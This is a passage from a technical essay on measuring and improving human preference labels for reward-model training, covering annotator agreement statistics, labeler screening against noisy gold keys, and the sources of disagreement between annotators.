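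In the 2019 OpenAI measurements, where people chose the best of four responses, the corrected figure for sentiment is 0.25/√(0.49 × 0.17), or about 0.87, so the low agreement between authors and labelers could come mostly from individual inconsistency. For summaries it is 0.17/√(0.48 × 0.28), or about 0.46. Inconsistency alone wouldn't produce a figure that low, which supports the suspicion that labelers applied their own standard. If every rate has the five-point margin reported for the authors, the standard errors are roughly 0.3 for sentiment and 0.2 for summaries, so only the summary figure is clearly below 1.

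The same calculation gives about 1.3 for the 2020 Reddit comparisons, which is impossible because a true correlation cannot exceed 1. This is the same contradiction among the three agreement rates, expressed as a correlation.

Spearman's correction assumes that one measure's errors are unrelated to the other's, and to the quality being measured. It removes only the part of people's judgments that doesn't repeat. If everyone in both groups overrates long responses, that shared bias counts as reliable agreement, and the corrected correlation can be 1.

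### Estimating accuracy without a perfect reference

Medicine has the same problem when a new diagnostic test can be compared only with an older test that also makes mistakes. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, point out that treating the older test as perfect biases the estimated error rates of the new one. One of their examples is computer diagnosis, which looks less accurate than it is when the physician's diagnosis is counted as correct.

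Their solution is to give both tests to two populations in which the disease is not equally common. A person can be positive on both tests, negative on both, positive on only the first, or positive on only the second. Since the total is known, these four counts give three independent pieces of information for each population, or six for the two together. There are also six unknowns: a false-positive rate and a false-negative rate for each test, and the share of each population with the disease. Six equations can determine six unknowns, so researchers can estimate the error rates of both tests without knowing who is ill.

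Hui and Walter tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. The two populations were 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 people from a study at a Missouri sanatorium. They estimated disease rates of 2.7% and 71.7%, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. An earlier study that gave both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis was confirmed by bacterial culture found miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is good, but this check covers only missed cases, not false alarms.

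The method has three requirements:

- Each test must have the same error rates in both populations.
- The tests' errors must be independent once the true state is known. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests that work differently, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example, two skin tests, is less reassuring.
- Someone must know that the standard test is better than chance. Otherwise the equations have a second, mirror-image solution that swaps the sick and the healthy.

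A team could try this on preference data, with a researcher and a labeler as the two tests. "Diseased" might mean that the newer model's response is better, and the two populations could be comparisons with a weak older model and comparisons with a strong one. The method requires each test's error rates to be the same in both populations, but they probably wouldn't be, because two responses are easier to judge when they are far apart in quality.

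With three judges, one population is enough to estimate each judge's error rates. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) illustrates this with three radiologists who looked for thickened lung linings in the chest X-rays of 1,692 men from asbestos mines and mills. The paper estimates that radiologists 1 and 3 each missed about a quarter of true cases, while radiologist 2 missed 36% and had more false alarms. Radiologist 2 may have been less skilled, but Walter and Irwig also suggest that radiologist 2 may have used different criteria or that radiologists 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes.

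That second explanation is a serious one for gold labels. If the judges' errors are independent, every comparison has a right answer and all comparisons are equally hard, then the accuracy r₁ of judge 1 follows from three chance-corrected agreement rates:

(2r₁ − 1)² = (agreement of 1 and 2) × (agreement of 1 and 3) / (agreement of 2 and 3)

Suppose a labeler and two researchers are each 85% accurate. Every pair should then have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.49. But if the two researchers share some mistakes, their agreement might be 0.65. The formula now gives the labeler an accuracy of 80% and each researcher 90%, although all three are equally good. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied this kind of distortion for medical tests. (The Dawid-Skene method, which weighs many judges' votes by their estimated accuracy, starts from the same independence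 assumption.)

### Does human agreement cap what a model can score?

A related dispute concerns programs that predict human labels. If two people agree only 73% of the time, it seems that no program could agree with them more often than that. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) is a version of this claim, that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. The paper compares the two across 13 language datasets. For Albanian and Spanish, the classifier did barely better than chance, but its performance was very close to the annotators' agreement with each other.

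Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, argue that a program can agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other. Under the independent-error model, two researchers who are each 84% accurate agree 73% of the time, because either can be wrong. A program that is always right agrees with each of them 84% of the time, since only the researcher makes mistakes.

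In the simplest simulation, two artificial annotators labeled items at random, with probabilities that depended on a single number. A standard statistical model learned from 1,000 of these labels, half from each annotator. On 100 new items, the annotators' chance-corrected agreement with each other averaged about 0.16, but the model's agreement with them averaged 0.35, because the model always picked the more likely label and the annotators often picked the other one.

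Richie and colleagues then gave the annotators different thresholds, made their choices more or less consistent, withheld from the model one of the two facts the annotators used, and added noise to the model's own choices. The model still came out ahead in 46 of 54 combinations. Different thresholds helped it, since it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It lost mainly when its own choices were noisy and it lacked an important part of the information the annotators had.

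Simulations with one or two variables can't show how often real programs exceed annotators' agreement, but Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier count of 20 language-processing systems that had done so. They suggest that people kept believing that agreement caps model scores partly because older models were too crude to exceed it. Noisy labels also lower both human agreement and model scores, which can make it look as if one limits the other.

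An agreement rate can provide a lower bound on accuracy rather than an upper bound on scores. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) distinguishes annotators' agreement, which anyone can observe, from their accuracy against the unseen truth, and includes a proof that a model's score against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on its true accuracy. The agreement formula gives a similar result for a single judge. If errors are independent, a labeler who is better than chance is at least as accurate as their agreement rate. Errors aren't independent in the padded-response example, where two researchers with 63% accuracy agree 73% of the time.

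A score can also exceed the perfect labeler's ceiling without any gain in accuracy. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes programs that classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. On a dataset called TUAB, their performance wasn't limited by the usual level of agreement between experts. According to the paper, this was because a single team had labeled the data, so a program could learn to copy that team's judgment. The same could happen with human labelers. The 84% ceiling applies if a researcher's mistakes are unpredictable, but a labeler who learns that the researcher always prefers bullet points can match the mistakes this preference causes. A labeler can also exceed the coin-flip ceiling if the researcher's seemingly random choices actually follow a stable habit.

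In *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018), an existing classifier did about as well as simulated human annotators on a small dataset of documents labeled as controversial or not. The paper concludes that nobody should believe a higher score on that dataset without more labels. On this reading, annotator disagreement limits what the data can demonstrate, but a better classifier might still exist.

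The limit depends on what counts as the correct answer. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, separates scoring against one randomly drawn annotator, against a majority vote, and against the full split of opinion. When scored against a randomly drawn annotator, the best any predictor can do is name the most popular label for every item, so the exact ceiling is the average share of people who choose that label. For the Reddit comparisons, this ceiling is 84% under independent errors and 73% under coin flips.

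Those shares are hard to estimate from a few people per item. Inoshita used a large collection of online comments labeled for emotion, with about 3.4 annotators each. Three people can happen to agree on an unclear item, so the simplest estimate understates disagreement. With seven emotion categories, different estimators put the unavoidable error between 26% and 39%. Across all the estimates, the unavoidable part of one classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103% of the total, and the highest figure would mean that the classifier had done better than is possible. The only claim that held up under every check was that at least about a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

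Researchers' gold sets usually have fewer judgments per comparison than that. With one researcher per comparison, the labels contain no information about disagreement. With two, a team can calculate an agreement rate, but a rate of 73% is compatible with any ceiling from 73% to 84%, even if the researchers share no mistakes.

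## What a noisy standard does to the selection of labelers

Suppose a team is hiring labelers, and good applicants pick the better response 90% of the time while weak ones do so 75% of the time. The team gives each applicant 50 comparisons and hires those who match the gold label on at least 42. If the gold labels contain no errors, 94% of the good applicants and 9% of the weak ones pass.

Now suppose the gold labels come from one researcher who is right 84% of the time, the estimate for the Reddit project under the independent-error model. By the agreement formula, a good applicant's expected score falls from 90% to 77%, and a weak applicant's from 75% to 67%. If the team keeps the pass mark at 42, it rejects most of the good applicants. Lowering the mark to 38 helps, but about a third of them still fail.

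| Gold labels | Comparisons | Pass mark | Good applicants who pass | Weak applicants who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 50 | 42 | 94% | 9% |
| One researcher, 84% accurate | 50 | 42 | 16% | 1% |
| One researcher, 84% accurate | 50 | 38 | 65% | 11% |
| One researcher, 84% accurate | 160 | 116 | 93% | 8% |

The noisy test has to be about three times as long as an error-free test to separate the two groups equally well. The gap between their expected scores shrinks from 15 points to about 10, which alone more than doubles the required length. Scores closer to 50% also vary more by chance, which accounts for the rest of the increase.

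These pass rates are averages over many possible keys, but a real team usually has one key and gives it to everybody. A typical key in this example has 8 wrong labels. With 4 wrong labels, 97% of good applicants would score at least 38, but with 12, only 16% would. About one key in twelve has 4 or fewer wrong labels, and about one in eleven has 12 or more. A team with a bad key would see many low scores and might well conclude that the applicants were poor.

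Some published tests look demanding once noise in the key is considered. Meta's test for *Llama 2* required annotators to match the key on at least 27 of 31 questions. If that key had been as noisy as a single researcher's labels on Reddit summaries, a labeler who was always right would have passed only 43% of the time. The key was probably better than that, since several team members contributed answers. For *HPSv3* (2025), an image-preference project, 20 professional artists labeled 600 pairs with a "convergence rate" of 80%, and annotators had to match the key on at least 16 of 20 randomly chosen pairs. If the rate means that an artist matches the key on 80% of pairs, 37% of professional artists would fail.

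Short tests add sampling error. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), 787 candidates rated 20 samples that experts had also scored. To pass, their ratings had to have a correlation of at least 0.65 with the experts' on every dimension of quality, and 167 candidates passed. With 20 samples, someone whose true correlation is 0.65 could easily score between 0.29 and 0.85.

### Selecting for the researcher's habits

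Random errors in a key cost good applicants the job. Systematic errors can also give the job to the wrong person.

Suppose the researcher's 8 mistakes all come from favoring formal prose. A careful applicant who is right on 90% of comparisons, regardless of tone, would match 38.6 of the 50 labels on average. A second applicant also favors formal prose, makes the same 8 mistakes, and is right on 75% of the other comparisons. This applicant would match 39.5 labels on average, despite being right on only 63% of the 50 comparisons. With a pass mark of 38, the careful applicant would pass 71% of the time and the second applicant 77%.

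This selection effect may help explain why labelers on the Reddit project matched researchers at least as often as researchers matched each other. Stiennon and colleagues kept new labelers who met minimum standards for speed and for agreement with the researchers, but nobody chose the researchers for agreeing with one another. If labelers' long-run agreement with researchers had averaged 73%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, keeping the better half would have raised the average to 77%. That assumes the team could identify the better half, but some labelers would have done well on a short test by luck. Training labelers on the researchers' choices would also have raised agreement. The figures can't show how much of the labelers' agreement came from good judgment and how much from shared taste.

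Screening against authors' labels doesn't guarantee agreement afterwards, even on questions of fact. For *VeriTrail*, a study of how to detect unsupported statements in model output, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had six freelancers check 42 claims against news articles, compared the results with their own labels, and kept four people. Those four and one of the authors then labeled the rest of the data. Chance-corrected agreement among the five was 0.49, or 0.68 on claims where nobody reported being uncertain. The author's label became the final one for 19% of claims, sometimes because there was no majority or the author had access to more articles, and sometimes because the authors decided that the annotators had missed evidence or misapplied the instructions. In those last cases, the authors' judgment determined both who was hired and which of their answers counted.

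A qualified person could also fail because the researchers see the task differently. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared the researchers who created MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, with experts they had recruited. Jha looked only at 246 cases in which each group was unanimous, and the two groups gave different verdicts in 30.5% of them. They named opposite winners in 8.5% of the 246 cases, so most of the differences came from one group calling a tie.

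### What filtering achieved

Hiring tests matter less if data from weaker labelers is still useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that removing the labels that looked worst generally made the reward model less accurate. Comparisons that labelers marked as low-confidence were less useful for training the reward model than high-confidence ones, but including them was still better than dropping them. Leaving out workers with poorer agreement rates didn't help either. The paper gives no figures for these experiments, and the team had already fired its worst performers, so the results apply only to the labelers who remained.

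A rough calculation shows why mediocre labels can be worth keeping. Put each labeler's accuracy on the scale where guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, and suppose that mistakes are independent and every label counts equally. The strength of the pooled data is then roughly

strength = (sum of the scores behind all labels)² / number of labels

Under this formula, adding a few labels from one more person improves the data if that person's score is more than half the average of the others. If the others are 90% accurate, their score is 0.8, so the new person needs a score above 0.4, which corresponds to 70% accuracy. The weak applicant at 75% would therefore improve the data slightly, while someone flipping a coin would make it worse.

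So removing grossly careless workers is still worthwhile. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) added simulated spammers to two sets of crowdsourced comparisons. The spammers made the standard Bradley-Terry model much worse at ranking the items, but methods that estimated each worker's competence, such as CrowdBT, still ranked them well.

Reward models can tolerate a fair amount of random noise in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% random labels scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, close to its score without noise. The score fell to 0.757 with 50% random labels and to 0.532, barely above guessing, with entirely random labels.

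Reward-model accuracy can hide some of the damage, though. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the chosen and rejected responses in part of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, a drop few quality checks would detect. But it also narrowed the gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. Swapping 16% of the labels halved that gap for one model, and swapping 33% halved it for a larger one. As more labels were swapped, the scores also correlated more strongly with response length. Stiennon and colleagues judged filtering by reward-model accuracy, so they could have missed this kind of harm.

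Other evidence favors strict filtering. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small language model labeled comparisons that the researchers used to train a larger one. Keeping only the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident gave an average accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 66.7% for all of its labels and 65.7% for human labels. This is the opposite of the Reddit result. One possible reason is that machine labels are cheap, so a team can discard 70% of them and still have plenty. A model's confidence may also predict its errors better than a person's rating on a nine-point scale predicts theirs.

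Filters that look for unusual answers have a different problem, because honest dissent is unusual too. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested common methods of detecting spammers on subjective tasks and found that some were far more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed. Most spammers' answers were distributed much like good annotators' answers. The few spammers who could be reliably identified tended to follow a fixed pattern, such as always giving the same response. The filters worked best when they removed very few people.

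Heavy filtering can look successful because removing low-agreement data automatically raises average agreement. *Reference-Free Image Quality Assessment for Virtual Try-On via Human Feedback* (2026) removed annotators who failed questions with obvious answers, gave the same response to more than 80% of tasks, or disagreed with the majority more than 60% of the time. These rules cut 1.15 million annotations to 480,000. It then discarded every questionnaire with chance-corrected agreement of 0.4 or less. Average agreement rose from 0.286 to 0.550, but that increase doesn't show that the remaining annotators were better at the task.

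Teams can respond to a low score without firing anyone. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to annotators with higher estimated reliability. Many of the lowest estimates belonged to people who had labeled only a few items, so a team that fired people based on those scores would often have acted on too little data. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of sentiment in comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, 2% of the items were gold checks. Annotators who fell below the standard stopped work, retrained on the relevant ambiguous cases, and requalified.

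### Alternatives to one researcher's key

One easy improvement is to divide the test items among several researchers. (Having several researchers vote on each item is a different remedy, which reduces errors in the key.) Suppose five researchers each label ten of the 50 comparisons. Only one has the weakness for formal prose, and the other four make just as many mistakes, but at random. The careful applicant's expected score stays at 38.6 because the key has as many errors as before. The expected score of the applicant who shares the weakness drops from 39.5 to 31.4, because only a fifth of the key comes from a researcher who has it.

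A team can also give the test to a second researcher and report that score beside the labelers' scores. In the example, a second researcher who is 84% accurate would match about 37 of the 50 labels on average and would reach the pass mark of 38 only 39% of the time. If the researcher failed, the team would probably reconsider the pass mark.

The baseline has to come from the same task, because researchers' agreement varies so much between tasks. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labeled 100 texts for each of 14 political science studies. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.02 for emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for negative campaigning. They recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other. On the emotive-rhetoric texts, however, a worker's low agreement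 with any one researcher would be almost no evidence of how well the worker labels.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) compares a model with a baseline of this kind. Experts agreed with each other on 71.4% of pairs of research reports, and the model's accuracy was 65.7%. The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on accuracy, but agreement between judges is not a ceiling, as Richie and colleagues argued.

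Other checks don't use researchers' gold labels. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to annotators whose own choices are inconsistent. This would catch someone who chooses at random but not someone who always picks the longer answer. For the Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), annotators explained some of their choices in writing, and auditors rated the explanations. An annotator can give a good reason even when the auditor disagrees about which response is better. The project removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks.

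### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a more formal comparison. They designed it to decide whether a language model can replace human annotators, but a team could put a human applicant in the model's place and use researchers as the annotators. It would then work like this:

1. At least three researchers and the applicant label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen comparisons.
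2. The team sets one researcher aside. For each comparison, it works out what share of the remaining researchers the applicant matches, and what share the set-aside researcher matches.
3. Whoever has the higher share gets a point. If the shares are equal, both do.
4. The team averages each person's points over all comparisons. The applicant beats that researcher if the applicant's average is significantly higher than the researcher's average minus an allowance, ε.
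5. The team repeats this with each researcher set aside and adjusts for having run several tests. An applicant who beats at least half of the researchers passes.

Suppose three researchers choose A, A and B. An applicant who chooses B ties with each of them. If the team sets aside a researcher who chose A, the other two are split, so the applicant and that researcher each match one of them. If it sets aside the researcher who chose B, neither that researcher nor the applicant matches the other two. By choosing B, the applicant would lose a point to every researcher only if all three had chosen A. With a single researcher's key, by contrast, any disagreement counts as an error, whatever the other researchers chose.

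The allowance needs care when the applicant is human. Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. Their reason is that a model is so much cheaper that a small loss of quality may be acceptable. If the three researchers are each 84% accurate and errors are independent, the expected difference between the applicant's average and a researcher's is 0.68 × (applicant's accuracy − 0.84). That is +0.04 for the good applicant and −0.06 for the weak one. Given enough comparisons, even the smallest suggested allowance would let both pass. With no allowance, the weak applicant would almost always fail, but the good one would need about 600 comparisons for an 80% chance of beating any one researcher.

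A judge can fail the test without being worse than the annotators. None of the six models that Calderon and colleagues tried passed on MT-Bench in their main experiment, although GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time and the experts agreed with each other 66% of the time. Each expert had labeled only about 82 of the items, and most items had two labels. A poor judge can also pass when the human annotators are weak, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree.

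*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the original test, removes the requirement that the same people label every item. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three or more human labels each, replaces one label per item with the candidate's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the candidate may increase disagreement by at most 10%. In simulations where the better annotator was known, AltRA-Test made more correct decisions than the original test, and about 100 items were often enough.

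The default margin also suits the hiring example better. Three researchers who are each 84% accurate have a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46, and a 10% increase in disagreement would lower it to 0.41. Replacing one researcher's labels with the good applicant's would raise agreement to 0.52. Using the weak applicant's labels instead would lower it to 0.38, so the weak applicant would fail. But if most of the researchers had the same weakness for formal prose, an applicant who shared it would still have an advantage on either test.

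Both tests also take a lot of researchers' time. Collecting three labels on each of 100 comparisons requires 300 judgments, which would take about 50 hours if the answers took as long to compare as WebGPT's did.

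## Why researchers disagree: slips, unclear rules and real differences

Two researchers may choose different responses because one overlooked something, the instructions were unclear, or they want different things from a model. Extra labels fix some of these problems and better rules fix others. Disagreement in preference data has at least five sources, and several can affect a single pair of responses.

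### Five sources

A slip is a choice that the judge would take back on a second look. In Anthropic's helpfulness data, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One response recommends a large dog bed, a throw pillow and toys. The other suggests talking with the dog and letting it tell you what it needs. The crowdworker chose the second response, but Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, consider the first clearly better. The worker may have liked the joke, in which case this wasn't a slip. Collecting more labels for each pair usually removes slips, because other judges are unlikely to slip on the same pair. Better rules do little to prevent slips caused by inattention.

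Voting works less well when the slip is a failure to notice something, because annotators who miss a problem can outvote the one who finds it. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), annotators reviewed their disagreements about whether texts contained factual inconsistencies. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one annotator had found a problem that the other had missed.

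The second source of disagreement is an instruction that can be read in two ways. Suppose researchers must pick the less harmful of two answers to "What happened on January 6th?" One answer wrongly describes a presidential election in Ukraine. The other correctly describes the attack on the US Capitol but insults the people who took part. A researcher who counts false information as harm may choose the second, while one who doesn't will choose the first. The Ukrainian answer comes from the annotation guidelines in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset on the safety of model answers, and the insulting one is made up for this example. The guidelines settle the question by counting errors as harmful only when they concern safety, law or morality. A rule like this removes the disagreement, while more labels would only show how many people read the instruction each way.

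Other pairs are nearly equal in quality. In one from Yeh and colleagues, a user asks which dog breed is the smallest. One response says it doesn't really know, and the other asks whether the user has a specific type of dog in mind. Neither answers the question, so a researcher who has to pick one will decide based on some minor detail and might decide differently next week. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* describes a range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on context, to answers that reflect no preference. More labels on such a pair would produce a split close to 50–50. A rule such as "when in doubt, choose the shorter response" would raise agreement but add no information about quality. Allowing ties is more honest, although judges differ on how small a difference counts as a tie.

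Researchers can also agree on the criteria and every fact but weigh the criteria differently. In the Reddit project's summaries of the bride's post, Summary A wrongly says she has doubts about trying on wedding dresses, but it mentions her problems with the bridal party. Summary B is accurate but leaves the bridal party out. The project's instructions list "essence" first and accuracy third, which seems to favor A, but they don't settle such trade-offs. More labels would show how many people favor each summary. A stricter rule, such as always putting accuracy first, would make the labels uniform, but an otherwise excellent summary could then lose because of a trivial error.

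Finally, researchers may have different values. For example, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and one response says none is acceptable while the other lists some methods. A researcher who thinks it is wrong to hit animals will probably prefer the first, and one who thinks owners should decide for themselves may prefer the second. Neither more labels nor better rules would remove this difference in values. A rule could make both researchers give the same label, but one of them would be applying a policy they disagree with.

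### Asking for problems instead of a winner

Weighing criteria differently was a particular problem for Ziegler and colleagues, who often disagreed with each other about the best response. They write that a person may have a clear idea of whether a summary is accurate, grammatical, free of repetition and complete, but choosing the best of four flawed summaries means trading one fault against another. This made consistent labeling difficult "for honest labelers (including the authors!)" and made careless labelers harder to detect.

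Their instructions left similar trade-offs open even in the sentiment task. Labelers had to consider the characters' moods, the narrator's mood and the mood implied by events, but they had no rule for weighing these when they conflicted, for example when a cheerful villain was winning.

The researchers regularly labeled results themselves to check their models, but they felt uneasy about publishing those numbers. The one exception was a count of summaries that contained only statements supported by the source, which is a much narrower judgment than choosing the best summary.

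They argue that more labels and averaging wouldn't solve all of these difficulties, so they suggest asking a different question where possible. A labeler could describe what is wrong with a summary or suggest a correction instead of choosing a winner. Two people who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that both problems are real. For the flea summaries, one person would write that A is wrong about Comfortis and the other that B never mentions harm to the dogs, and each could confirm the other's point by rereading the post.

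A team that trains a reward model on comparisons would still have to weigh the listed problems to decide which summary is better. Corrections avoid this difficulty because the corrected summary can be compared with the original. In a small test in the later Reddit project, labelers edited summaries to improve them. Other labelers, who didn't know which version had been edited, preferred the edited one about 86% of the time, well above labelers' usual rate of agreement. However, they preferred it more often when the edit made the summary longer (89%) than when it made it shorter (76%).

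### How often each source occurs

The most detailed study of why people disagree about model responses is *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses the individual labels behind two datasets:

- MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four of 189 annotators. They said which response was better and whether the difference was slight or significant, or they called a tie.
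- HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five of roughly 1,000 US crowdworkers. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the study treats the difference between the two scores as a preference. The usual public version of this dataset leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues put them back.

A pair of responses counts as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other, so near-ties can't explain all the disagreement.

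Zhang and colleagues then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": a self-description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
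| Format | A numbered list or headings in a comparison of hot pots | 20% | 32% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | The question about disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A garbled sum, declined or attempted | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Ideas for a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
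| Two ways of refusing | A question with a prejudiced premise | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | A wrong method in a number theory answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues' numbers don't fully support their conclusion that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. The last row of their table covers the model's errors, and no row covers annotators' slips, so the table can't show how common slips are. They also sorted only pairs on which annotators diverged. Pairs on which everyone agrees often differ in length and format too, so a difference in length doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement.

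Sorting the causes of disagreement required judgment, and the researchers agreed moderately well when they did it. Three authors independently sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 on a strict measure, which requires two people to choose exactly the same set of causes. On a measure that gives credit for overlapping sets, agreement was 0.68 and 0.62.

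Yeh and colleagues also asked annotators to explain their choices on Anthropic's data. They had eight high-scoring reward models judge the pairs, then drew 160 pairs that varied in how strongly the models supported the original label. Three annotators judged each of these pairs again and could answer that both responses were good or both were bad.

The researchers attributed 64% of cases to mislabeling where the original label conflicted with all eight reward models and most of the new annotators, but only 2% where the three new annotators disagreed among themselves. They attributed 37% of the cases in the second group to different thresholds (for example, one person thought both responses were bad and another thought one was acceptable), 29% to different criteria, and 28% to questions that depend on the user's tastes, such as requests for travel tips.

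Slips probably explain some wrong labels, but few of the cases where attentive people disagree. The samples were small, and "mislabeling" partly means that the reward models and new annotators shared a different view. Still, the eight models unanimously rejected only about 7% of the labels in the whole dataset, so mislabeling of this kind would affect less than 5% of it.

### What reward models do with divided pairs

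When annotators disagree about a pair, the training data usually still records one winner, and reward models then treat the pair much like any other. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on combined labels to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores. The average gap between its scores for the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called a tie. The gap was 1.22 when annotators disagreed on the winner and 1.34 when they had significant preferences in both directions, so it was almost as large for the most divided pairs as for pairs with a clear winner.

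The size of the gap also didn't identify the divided pairs. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, standard reward models scored 0.40 to 0.49 at telling significantly divided pairs from agreed ones. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's choice didn't help. Models that also predicted how much people would differ scored up to 0.65.

Language models acting as judges behaved similarly. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner about as often when people diverged (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). When people were divided over whether a model should have refused a request, the judge favored the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A single gold label on such a pair has the same drawback, because it treats one side's answer as correct.

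### What clearer rules achieved

The BeaverTails team initially asked annotators to judge whether each answer was safe and rank the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, all in one step. The rule for harmlessness was unclear, and during the first two weeks researchers and annotators disagreed about it so often that much of the ranking data was unusable. They disagreed mainly about whether an incorrect answer is harmful and about how a model should handle topics such as gun control and marijuana legalization.

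Ji and colleagues decided that their criteria had been too simple, so they split the task into two stages. Annotators first checked each answer, together with its question, against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm, and an answer counted as safe only if it passed all of them. They then ranked the answers. Agreement between researchers and annotators rose by about 15% in quality checks.

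The paper doesn't specify whether this means 15 percentage points or a relative increase of 15%. The team also changed the criteria and the procedure together, while annotators were gaining experience, so the new criteria may not account for the whole increase. But the explanation is plausible, because the new guidelines directly addressed both disputes. They classified strong opinions on controversial topics as unsafe and called for a neutral account of both sides. That rule imposes one answer to a disagreement about values, since some people think neutrality on certain questions is itself wrong.

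Crowdworkers still agreed much less on rankings than on safety labels. In the larger version of the dataset, they agreed on 81.7% of safety labels but only 62.4% of helpfulness preferences and 60.9% of harmlessness preferences. Corrected for chance, agreement was roughly 0.63 for safety, 0.25 for helpfulness and 0.22 for harmlessness. All of these workers had matched the research team on at least 90% of a screening test. The detailed categories helped people decide whether an answer was safe but gave little guidance on which of two safe answers was better.

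Coders who follow the same rules can also agree on a wrong answer. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, cite a UCLA research project that classified television shows by how violent they were. The coders agreed closely, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept. Kraus and Kroll recommend fixing mistakes and unclear guidelines but warn against trying to define every vague concept exhaustively.

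### Asking the same person again

Relabeling after a delay helps separate passing causes of disagreement from lasting ones, which a single round of labels can't do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a statistical framework that separates the difficulty of an item, an annotator's stable tendencies, how particular annotators relate to particular items, and lapses caused by things like tiredness. If two people judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of fractures, and one says true both times while the other says false, the difference is stable and may come from medical knowledge. If one person first accepts and later rejects the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, distraction is a more likely cause.

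For comparisons, a team needs to know how often people repeat their own choices and how often two people agree on the same pairs. Suppose one researcher would choose response A with probability p and another with probability q. If repeated judgments are independent, then

average rate of repeating one's own choice − rate of agreeing with each other = (p − q)²

Two researchers with the same tendencies agree with each other as often as they repeat their own choices. The Reddit researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. If they had also repeated their own choices only 73% of the time, lasting differences between them would explain none of their disagreement. If they had repeated 95% of their choices, lasting differences would explain 22 of the 27 points of disagreement.

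If two people with identical tastes were both as inconsistent as the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they would agree just 68% of the time, so much disagreement can arise without any difference of opinion. Because slight preferences were especially unstable, the project tested its models only on pairs for which people had strong preferences.

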